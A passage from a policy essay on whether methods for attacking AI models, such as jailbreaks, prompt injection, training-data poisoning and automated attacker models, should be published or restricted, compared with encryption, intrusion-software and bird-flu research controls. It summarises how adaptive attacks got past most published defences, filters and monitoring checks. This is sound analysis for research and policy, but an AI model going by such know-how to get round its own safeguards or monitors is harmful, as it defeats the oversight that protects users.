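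The record on hacking tools consists mostly of predictions and a few anecdotes. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Japan and blamed the difficulty of handling export rules for exploits found at the event. The blog RCE Security describes a student who didn't publish his full dissertation because he couldn't tell what the Wassenaar definitions covered. That account is second-hand and comes from an opponent of the control.

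Both cases also date from before the 2017 amendments, and no known study has counted how many researchers dropped projects or kept security flaws to themselves, so the number could be in the dozens or the thousands. The evidence that the wording was unclear is much stronger. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) place the dispute in the longer history of such controls but still find many difficult problems in defining cyber weapons. Unclear rules can deter a student who has no lawyer, even if no official would have prosecuted.

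### Could the US government require permission to publish an attack?

A general requirement to get a licence before publishing a paper on attacking AI models would probably be unconstitutional. Although Mark and Scher (2025) want the government to be able to restrict dangerous AI, they conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be "a classic prior restraint" and that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind models.

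An exception exists for publications that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. In 1979 a federal judge used this reasoning to block the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A paper on how to make chatbots ignore their safeguards falls far short of that standard. Working instructions for taking over an AI agent that controls part of the power grid, published before anyone could fix the weakness, might come closer.

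Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, source code for an attack would have some free speech protection, but the government could cite what the code does to justify restricting it. Attack examples written in English may be better protected, since the Ninth Circuit thought Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of free speech than his code. That argument is less convincing for thousands of machine-generated strings that nobody intends to read.

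Model weights are the least settled case because people don't read them or use them to explain ideas to each other. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, therefore treats them mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them. Another essay on the legal site Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". That claim seems harder to defend for an attacker model, which people want for its ability to break other systems. No court has decided the question.

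Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system. Going by the Ninth Circuit's reasons in Bernstein's case, a licensing system would need at least clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. Existing export law would be a poor basis for one, because the 2018 export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency decisions.

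Requiring a licence for private transfers would be easier to defend than requiring one for publication. The courts objected most strongly to the encryption rules where those rules stopped scientists from communicating with one another. A company that sells an unpublished attack tool to a foreign intelligence service is supplying a product, whatever ideas it contains.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

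A hardened model resembles encryption, since both protect whoever owns them, including people the government would rather leave unprotected. A model trained to attack other models is much closer to intrusion software, since no technical feature separates its use in testing from its use in crime. A control on "software that defeats an AI model's safeguards" would repeat the mistake made with intrusion software in 2013, by covering the automated red-teaming systems that NVIDIA and Capital One built as well as any built for crime.

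The later test, whether the owner has given permission, is better but also has a weakness when applied to AI. Many outside researchers jailbreak commercial models without asking the developer. If they needed the developer's permission to share their tools abroad, it could approve friendly testers and refuse critics. A rule for AI would probably have to protect good-faith testing that the developer hasn't approved, provided the testers don't touch other people's accounts or data.

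Flaws in models are also often harder to repair than flaws in software. A programmer can usually find and change the faulty lines. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, with no single faulty line to correct, so the developer has to retrain the model or put a filter around it. A filter can also interfere with legitimate work, as Anthropic's did in June. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can update it for every user at once, while ordinary software can stay vulnerable for years because its owners don't install the patch.

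That advantage disappears when the developer releases the weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) notes that developers lose control at that point, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The forum post *The Open Weight Paradox*, by contrast, argues that nobody can meaningfully control published weights.

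Nobody can recall published exploit code, but the owner of a vulnerable server normally wants to install the patch. Someone who uses an open model to write malware wants the jailbreak to keep working and will keep the old version. Giving the developer time to fix a jailbreak before it is published therefore does little to stop misuse of copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a jailbreak for such a model may also add little harm, since a skilled user can train the safeguards out of the weights. Prompt injection is more like an ordinary software flaw, because the victim owns the AI agent and has good reason to update it.

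A released attacker model creates a longer-lasting problem than a single exploit. An exploit loses most of its value once people install the patch, but anyone with the model's weights can train it further against newer targets. The encryption cases offer little guidance here because they concerned human-readable source code. The case for a narrow control is therefore stronger for the weights than for the paper describing their training.

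## What happened when virus research was classed as dual-use?

The rules on encryption and hacking tools dealt mainly with software, but in 2012 the Dutch government applied export law to a scientific paper. It made the virologist Ron Fouchier get a licence before publishing a study of bird flu. The United States has relied more on research grants, which let it set conditions for scientists without licensing what they write. Those conditions have become much broader since 2012, and a scientist who breaches them can now lose five years of federal funding.

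### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it didn't spread from person to person. In September 2011 Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals most used to study human flu, and that it had taken only a few mutations. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar work with similar results. The US government had funded both projects. People worried that publishing the method might help someone start a pandemic.

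Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that could be misused, to review both drafts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out details of the methods. Certain authorised researchers would still get the full versions, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* explains. The US health department supported the advice, but the board had no legal power to enforce it. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented in scientific research.

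In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of work. The halt, which *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* attributes to a group of 40 scientists, lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March and cleared both papers, according to *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017). The plan to reserve the methods for approved readers never took effect. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, but Fouchier's still had to wait for the Dutch government.

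### An export licence for a paper

The American debate took Dutch officials by surprise. Many wanted to stop publication but had no law designed for that. They saw an export licence as their only tool, according to slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva posted by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021). H5N1 was on the EU control list, so unpublished information on how to make a modified form could count as controlled technology. Sending the manuscript to an American journal could then count as an export.

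Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the possible penalty for going ahead without a licence at six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June. The procedure delayed the paper by only weeks, but Erasmus wanted a court to decide whether the government could demand a licence at all.

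In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, citing among other things a United Nations Security Council resolution against the spread of weapons. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would need permits too. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding who was right. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had nothing to appeal against because it had asked for a licence and got one, so the lower court should never have heard the case.

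Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity and ethics researcher, told Arms Control Law that scientists generally assumed they still needed a licence. Anyone challenging the requirement would have to go to court before applying, and would presumably have to hold back the paper in the meantime. The Erasmus case ended about three years after Fouchier got the licence. Few researchers could wait that long to publish, so it may stay unclear for some time whether a licence is required.

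The main legal argument was whether the study counted as basic research, which the EU rules exempt. Fouchier claimed that it did, but van der Bruggen points out that Fouchier elsewhere described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. A practical aim makes the exemption harder to claim, and the same would apply to a European team that builds attacks to harden AI assistants.

The licence requirement also didn't fit how scientists communicate. Fouchier had already announced the first results in Malta without a licence, and later stopped discussing the disputed details. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal might not formally need a licence, even though people abroad could read it online within minutes. As far as he knew, neither court had dealt with this.

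The Netherlands had also tried self-regulation. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the country's biosecurity code of conduct, adopted in 2007, and believed the project complied with it. Van der Bruggen defends such codes as a way to make people think about risks, but accepts that they don't determine whether a particular experiment is acceptable.

### Conditions on American research money

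The United States has two main systems for overseeing dangerous pathogens. The select-agent laws control who may hold or transfer listed germs and toxins. Congress created these controls in 1996 and tightened them after the 2001 anthrax mailings, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* explains. The other system, for "dual-use research of concern", mainly sets conditions on federal grants.

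The White House issued its first policy on such research on 29 March 2012, in the middle of the H5N1 dispute (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). A project needed special review only if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and fell under one of seven types of experiment, such as making a vaccine less effective or helping a virus to spread. At first, the funding agencies did the checking. A second policy in 2014 required scientists to alert their universities, which had to evaluate the project and report to the government or risk losing federal money.

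These two tests kept the number of reviews small. The list of 15 pathogens first excluded most biology research, and limiting review to seven types of experiment then excluded nearly all the rest. When officials checked a few hundred projects on the listed pathogens, only a handful met the criteria for special attention, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

In October 2014 the government also paused funding for new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new framework required funding agencies to flag proposals that could produce a pandemic virus. The agencies could then refuse funding or require extra safety measures. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that critics complained the reviews were largely secret and covered only research the US government funded.

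In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the earlier rules into a single policy covering more experiments. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes it as broader than the old rules but narrower than an earlier proposal. Scientists who broke the rules, and their institutions, could lose access to federal funds. According to The Dispatch, gain-of-function work aimed at countermeasures, such as testing antiviral drugs, did not need review under the policy.

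Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but was disappointed that the public would not get details of the risky projects. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an order on 5 May to replace it.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

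Trump's order targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a germ or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped accepting applications for such work, as its *Implementation Update* (2025) announced. In June it said it would end support for existing projects of this kind run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or places with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

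The suspensions covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 科技导报's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics said tuberculosis was a poor target because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

The replacement, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came more than 14 months after the order. The United States Government (2026) describes it as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. It can apply to any microorganism or biological toxin capable of causing harm. Agencies may not fund an experiment that seeks one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if it could also seriously damage society. If a project only has the potential to do this, a single independent body must review it, ideally within 90 days.

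Applicants must do most of the screening. For every proposal, the lead scientist must state in writing whether it meets the definition, and the institution must certify the statement under penalty of law. Institutions with potentially dangerous projects need a review group of at least five experts. They must also train researchers every year and report risky work that other funders pay for. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not risky.

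If an experiment turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report such a result, both the scientist and the institution can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. As written, the rules therefore allow a researcher to be penalised for an honest mistake.

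Lipsitch was less impressed this time, saying that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in an article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Lipsitch's criticism is the hardest to dismiss because he supports stricter rules and had praised the previous version.

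The new system was not yet fully working in mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. One passage of the policy gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance, a period that ended on 17 November, but another allows 180 days. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* page, which tracks new research rules and had entries up to 16 November, still listed the policy under future changes and showed no NIH guidance. By then, projects suspended in June 2025 had been waiting about 17 months.

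The policy is less strict about software. A scientist may use federal money to design a new pathogen on a computer, unless the work involves a country or organisation of concern. The restrictions start when somebody proposes to make the pathogen. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor the use of AI in biology. Even the strictest American policy on dual-use biology therefore gives little support for banning an AI method only because someone could misuse it.

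### How much did the rules slow research?

The best measurements concern the older select-agent laws. In 2010 Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, examined published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. They counted papers, authors and collaborations, and used a bacterium outside the select-agent rules as a comparison. Their most striking result was a fall in the number of papers for each $1 million of research funding. The review *Pathogen Security* gives these figures:

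| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Comparison bacterium | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told The Scientist, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that the cost of research had risen perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. But it also rose for the comparison bacterium. If the cost for the listed germs would otherwise have followed the same trend, the laws raised it about 3.7-fold for anthrax (5.7 ÷ 1.5, calculated before rounding) and 1.5-fold for Ebola. A 2010 press report says the comparison figure did not change, in which case Casman's larger estimates would stand.

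Even the smaller estimates may overstate the laws' effect. The government greatly increased spending on biodefence after the anthrax letters. New money often goes into laboratories and equipment that produce few papers at first, so a sudden increase can lower the number of papers per dollar even without a new rule. With only two listed pathogens and one comparison, the study can't separate these explanations very well.

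The field seems to have grown after 2002, as measured by papers per year, total authors and new authors, though authors also left faster than before. The laws probably made research more expensive, while the extra funding more than made up for it. A field without such an increase might have done worse.

No known study has made a similar measurement for the dual-use policies of 2012 to 2024, and the 2026 policy is too new for one. The select-agent figures also apply only partly to AI. Those laws regulate the possession of dangerous material, so they add costs for secure storage and staff checks, which a paper on jailbreaks would not need. The figures would be more relevant to a rule that required laboratories to store the weights of trained attacker models securely.

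### An AI version of the seven outcomes

An AI equivalent is easy to write for each of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. The versions below are only analogies, and no government is known to have proposed them, but they show what a rule copied from biology might cover.

| Outcome in biology | Nearest equivalent in alignment research | Routine testing it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Making an agent more harmful | Training a model to give better help with serious crimes, to measure the worst case | Little, apart from tests of dangerous abilities |
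| Making immunity or a vaccine ineffective | Defeating a model's adversarial training | Nearly every serious test of a defence |
| Resisting treatment or evading detection | Getting past filters and monitoring systems | Most red-teaming of models in use |
| Making an agent more stable or easier to spread | Making an attack survive updates or pass from one AI agent to another | Checks on whether an attack still works after a fix |
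| Infecting new kinds of host | Making an attack work on more models | Most comparisons between models |
| Making hosts more susceptible | Weakening a model's safety training, for example with altered data | Stress tests of later training |
| Recreating an extinct agent | Reviving a jailbreak that developers have fixed | Repeating old attacks to check that the fixes hold |

The row on vaccines shows the problem most clearly, because researchers normally test an AI defence by trying to defeat it, whereas virologists can do much useful work without trying to defeat a vaccine. Mądry and colleagues invited exactly the work this row describes when they asked people to attack their network for handwritten digits. The row on susceptible hosts would cover the work of Baines and colleagues, who altered 2% of a model's training examples to see whether its principles would survive.

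A rule limited to the first row would burden researchers less, but it probably wouldn't cover GPT-Red, an attacker that makes it easier to get a bad result from another model without making the result any worse. An exemption for defensive work, like the one for countermeasures in the 2024 policy, would help OpenAI, which used GPT-Red's attacks in training, but it might not help Padmakumar and colleagues, who built an attacker and left the defence for later.

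The biology policy also limits its scope to experiments that could have "significant negative societal consequences", and an AI version would depend heavily on that condition. The condition would easily exclude the digit network but would be harder to apply to prompt injection, because the harm depends on what an AI agent can access. An attack that makes a shopping assistant buy the wrong shoes might also make a bank's assistant move money.

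The 2026 policy's probability threshold would also be hard to apply to AI research. Under the policy, an experiment has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, an attacker making 2,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰). Experts could reasonably disagree about whether to use the rate per attempt or the chance over many attempts.

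The duty to stop work after an unexpected result would suit AI research badly, because stress-testers look for unexpected failures and usually need to repeat and vary a test to know what they have found. Virologists have a good reason to stop first, since a modified virus could escape from the laboratory and spread by itself. A jailbreak in a closed test can't do that, although an automated attacker with access to the live internet comes closer.

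### Why AI has no list of agents

The 2012 and 2014 policies kept ordinary biology out of review largely by covering only 15 pathogens and toxins. Officials could try to limit the review of AI research in the same way by listing particular models, but they would have to decide how much a model must change before it is no longer the one on the list. Developers replace their models within months, and anyone with the weights of an open model can copy it, retrain it or merge it with another. Pathogens are easier to list because they have a fairly stable identity and a known record of harm, and a laboratory has to obtain and store a sample.

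In red-teaming, the danger may come from a model other than the one being tested. A researcher can develop an attack on a small, harmless model and then find that it works on a much more powerful one. A list of powerful models would miss the first stage of that project, and expanding it to every model that might help with the project would bring in nearly all of them.

Lists have gaps in biology as well. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the select-agent rules cover only whole genomes, which leaves out shorter sequences that could be dangerous. The United States has now dropped the list from its grant policy, partly to widen the policy's coverage, but so far even Lipsitch can't confidently interpret the new rule. A dual-use policy for AI would probably be just as hard to interpret at first.

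Listing harms might work better than listing models. A rule could cover attacks designed to get help with biological weapons or to take control of a power grid. That would leave out attacks on image classifiers and most academic jailbreaks. But it would restrict biosecurity testing the most, which export controls already delay.

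## Should attack and stress-testing methods be published?

Publishing an attack on AI models helps both attackers and defenders. Which group gains more depends mainly on whether the developer can fix the weakness and how soon attackers would have found it anyway. When a company runs the model on its own computers, researchers can usually tell the company first and publish once it has a fix. When the model's weights are public, nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded, so the case for withholding a working attack is stronger. That case weakens as AI agents become able to find such attacks by themselves.

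In the United States, the decision to publish attack and stress-testing methods rests mostly with researchers, their employers and publishers, because a general rule requiring permission to publish such papers would probably be unconstitutional.

### GPT-2 and the example of computer security

AI researchers argued publicly about this in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news, so it held back the larger versions and released them in stages, ending with the largest that November. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

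*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious group could do the same, which would make OpenAI's delay pointless. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, added that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that defenders could study the threat. The team published Grover's code but at first gave the larger model's weights only to researchers who asked by e-mail. It made the weights public several months later.

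Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous and gave that as a reason for openness.

The Brown students showed that two capable people could copy GPT-2 within months, but that doesn't mean every spammer could. Later models also weakened one objection to OpenAI's caution, that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer for propaganda. Grover and a Salesforce model soon gave users more control, for example by letting them supply a headline. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a piece of research by the later models and methods it is likely to lead to.

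### Who gains from a published attack

Shevlane and Dafoe wanted a way to judge such cases without assuming that AI works like ordinary software. They ask only whether publication increases or reduces deliberate misuse, and treat the other benefits of open science separately.

Publication helps attackers most when they couldn't have found a method alone but can use it once someone has explained it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency may be above it because its own experts would have found the method, while a petty criminal may be below it and unable to follow the paper. Who falls in the zone also depends on what the researchers release. An original idea mostly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help people who couldn't afford the computing power to train a model.

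The benefit to defenders of publishing an attack depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many more people will now work on it, whether a good fix exists, and whether the fix will reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws are usually easy to fix widely, since the maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Locks are harder to fix: in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Publishing nuclear engineering helps defenders even less, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build better shelters.

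Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. If every group reasons this way, every dangerous result will come out, so they want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. This is good advice for conferences and funders, because they can set rules for many people, but it is harder on a student, since withholding a result achieves nothing if a rival publishes it the next week.

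They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security, mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason applies more to fake text and cloned voices than to attacks on models. Attacks on company-run models are fairly similar to ordinary software flaws, since one update can protect every user, but attacks on released weights are more like the master keys.

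Most stress-testing raises less concern than either. Knowing that the bird classifier relies on backgrounds is useful to people who train classifiers and hardly anyone else. The experiment by Baines and colleagues is a little more sensitive because it shows how few altered examples can undo a model's principles. But a saboteur would still need access to the training data, and a developer who doesn't know about the problem has no reason to check for it.

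### A worked timeline

Suppose a researcher finds a way past a model's safeguards that others would take 12 months to find, and the developer needs 3 months to fix the flaw. Suppose also that attackers use the method as soon as they have it, and that the developer starts work as soon as it hears of the flaw or the attacks begin. We can roughly measure the harm by the number of months attackers have a working method.

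If the researcher publishes at once, attackers can use the flaw for 3 months. If the researcher tells the developer privately and publishes after the fix, attackers never use it. If the researcher says nothing, attackers find the flaw in month 12 and the developer fixes it in month 15. Silence therefore delays the 3 months of attacks but doesn't shorten them, and could easily make them longer, because the developer may not notice the attacks straight away.

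More generally, suppose others need *r* months to find the attack independently and a fix takes *f* months. Immediate publication exposes users for *f* months. A private report exposes them for *f* − *r* months, or not at all if *r* is longer than *f*. Silence exposes them for at least *f* months, starting in month *r*.

The answer changes if the developer has released the weights. Suppose people keep using the model for three years. The developer can fix its next version but not the copies already released. Attackers have 36 months to use the method if the researcher publishes immediately, 33 if the researcher waits three months, and 24 if the researcher tells no one. If the researcher tells only the developer, attackers still have 24 months, but the developer can protect the next version.

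| What the researcher does | Company-run model, others need 12 months | Company-run model, others need 2 months | Released weights, others need 12 months | Released weights, others need 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | 3 months of exposure | 3 | 36 | 36 |
| Tells the developer, then publishes after 3 months | 0 | 1 | 33 | 34 |
| Says nothing | 3, starting after a year | 3, starting after two months | 24 | 34 |

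Counting months leaves out the number of attackers. If publication reveals a flaw in a company-run model to 50 criminal groups, and only two would have found it on their own, immediate publication leads to 150 group-months of attacks, compared with 6 under silence. But publication also warns other developers whose models have the same flaw. The figures for released weights are more realistic for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because a skilled user can remove an open model's safeguards without a jailbreak.

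Developers and researchers disagree about how long it takes to fix a jailbreak. Google has said it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's 18-day fix in June supports their view, though it dealt with only one technique. If Google is right, a researcher who waits for a complete fix may never publish. Software researchers avoid this problem by setting a deadline, commonly up to 90 days, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

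Some developers restrict discussion of jailbreaks even after fixing them. Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons bars participants from discussing even resolved ones without its consent, and OpenAI's has similarly broad confidentiality terms. In the timeline, publishing after the fix does not further expose a company-run model. A permanent ban is therefore hard to justify on safety grounds unless the jailbreak also works on other models, in which case their developers need to know about it too.

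### The case for withholding attacks

The usual argument for restriction starts with models whose weights have been released, because nobody can fix them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight such models for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They gave each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised with known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. The team published the overall results but withheld the attack prompts, the code, the names of the attacks, and each model's results for particular types of harm.

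Maple and colleagues judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, reasoning that nobody can take back a published result. They see more danger in attacks that work on many models or that developers can't block with a central patch. They also worry that developers who had the test prompts would train their models to pass the tests without making the models more robust.

The worry about cheating is probably the team's best reason for not publishing the attacks. The team took all its attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could probably find most of them. Publication would mainly add a tested selection with working code, which would be more useful to someone with little skill.

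Patrick Fussell, who leads a team at IBM that simulates cyber-attacks, thinks AI has made this problem more serious. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he recalls that government-backed hackers took up Mimikatz, a public security tool, almost as soon as it came out. He supported sharing anyway, because beginners used to need time and practice to turn a published technique into an attack, and defenders could use the delay. Language models now learn from published posts and code and can help a beginner build an attack. Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups.

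Fussell admits that newcomers would then find it harder to learn the trade. He also counts a wider gap between professional attackers-for-hire and everyone else as a benefit, though it is one that favors the professionals. But his point about skill is serious. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons. These members may be in the Goldilocks zone, able to copy a technique but not to invent one.

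Another worry is that published safety work will speed up AI development, as training from human feedback probably did. The LessWrong post *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares research to the "tech tree" in a strategy game, where each technology a player unlocks makes others easier to reach. Some branches lead to a safe superintelligence and others to an unsafe one, and many players want whichever is nearest. The value of a result therefore depends on what people already know and what they will do next.

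The post uses robustness as an example. A safety researcher may want a system that copes with unusual inputs as one step in a longer plan, but someone else can use the same method to build a more capable system and ignore the rest of the plan. Researchers also can't always assume that their own paper will make no difference. A leading machine-learning conference had about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning in 2022, by the post's count, so one good paper might be a fiftieth of that small field's work.

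The tech-tree argument can also favour publication. A new attack algorithm does defenders little good if nobody knows how to train a model to resist it. The same algorithm is much more useful to developers once they can feed attacks straight into training, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. According to the post, doing research and keeping it secret has only "niche uses". It mostly advises people to avoid work that others shouldn't know about, and warns that secrets lose their value quickly. One of the few reasons it gives for not publishing is learning something surprising halfway through a project. The argument's weakness is that nobody can see the whole tree, so sensible people can easily disagree about where a result leads.

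### The case for publishing them

Defences that look strong in their designers' own tests often fail when somebody else attacks them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, gave them plenty of computing power, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

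| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

One of the defences that relied on training let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but 96% of the adapted ones. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 people, who between them succeeded in every case the team evaluated. On a smaller set of tests comparing people with an automated search, people succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

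Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals could misuse their methods, but think that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous" because people would go on relying on defences that don't work. Real success rates would often be lower than theirs, because their attackers had some advantages over most criminals, such as large computing budgets and access to the filters' scores for how likely a message was to be an attack.

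The study shows that weak tests mislead people, but it doesn't directly show that secret tests do. The designers overrated their defences even though they had published them, and a company could hire a strong team to attack its product in private. Still, other researchers could correct these mistakes because most of the defences were public, and a company has less reason than they do to announce that its product has failed.

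One result gives a rough measure of how much secrecy helps a defender. Attackers beat one of the hidden checks 76% of the time when they knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked. Secrecy helped, but the check still failed too often to be much use.

Someone who favours restriction could accept all of this and still object to releasing the attacks, since a success rate is enough to show that a defence has failed. But defenders also need strong attacks for training, and the results of Nasr and colleagues confirm that a fixed set of old attacks isn't enough. Defenders therefore need the algorithm that generates attacks more than a list of successful prompts, which an unskilled attacker would prefer. This is a good reason to publish methods more freely than working examples.

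Withholding the details also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Maple and colleagues found that the AI judges in their benchmark tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and the team isn't yet sure why. Other researchers could help explain this if they had the prompts and answers. The benchmark offers access to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, but it has so far reported only one review, by one of MLCommons's own members.

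Secrecy can also give the leading companies more power. If only OpenAI has GPT-Red, OpenAI can test its models in ways that nobody else can check. Gleave and Barton-Cooper complain that confidentiality agreements protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They still think a powerful jailbreak should stay private until the developer has fixed it.

The remaining argument for publication is that determined attackers will find the same flaws anyway. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents invented new attack algorithms, uses this argument to defend releasing all its attacks and code. Gleave and Barton-Cooper provide some support for it, reporting that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Shevlane and Dafoe would reply that it is a mistake to consider only the most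 capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power.

People who study the same kind of attack disagree about whether to publish it. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, rejects the view that researchers should keep prompt injections from attackers as they would unpatched software flaws. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) promises open code and full transcripts of attacks on models with released weights, but withholds the attacks that worked on commercial systems. Withholding those attacks makes sense as a temporary measure while the companies work on a fix. After that, they should be safer to publish than the attacks on released models, because nobody can fix a model whose weights are already public.

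### What secrecy has cost inventors

Studies of secret patents give an idea of what happens when the law forbids publication. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can, for national-security reasons, order an inventor to keep an application secret. An inventor who reveals it can go to prison for up to two years. Each order lasts one year, but the government can renew it.

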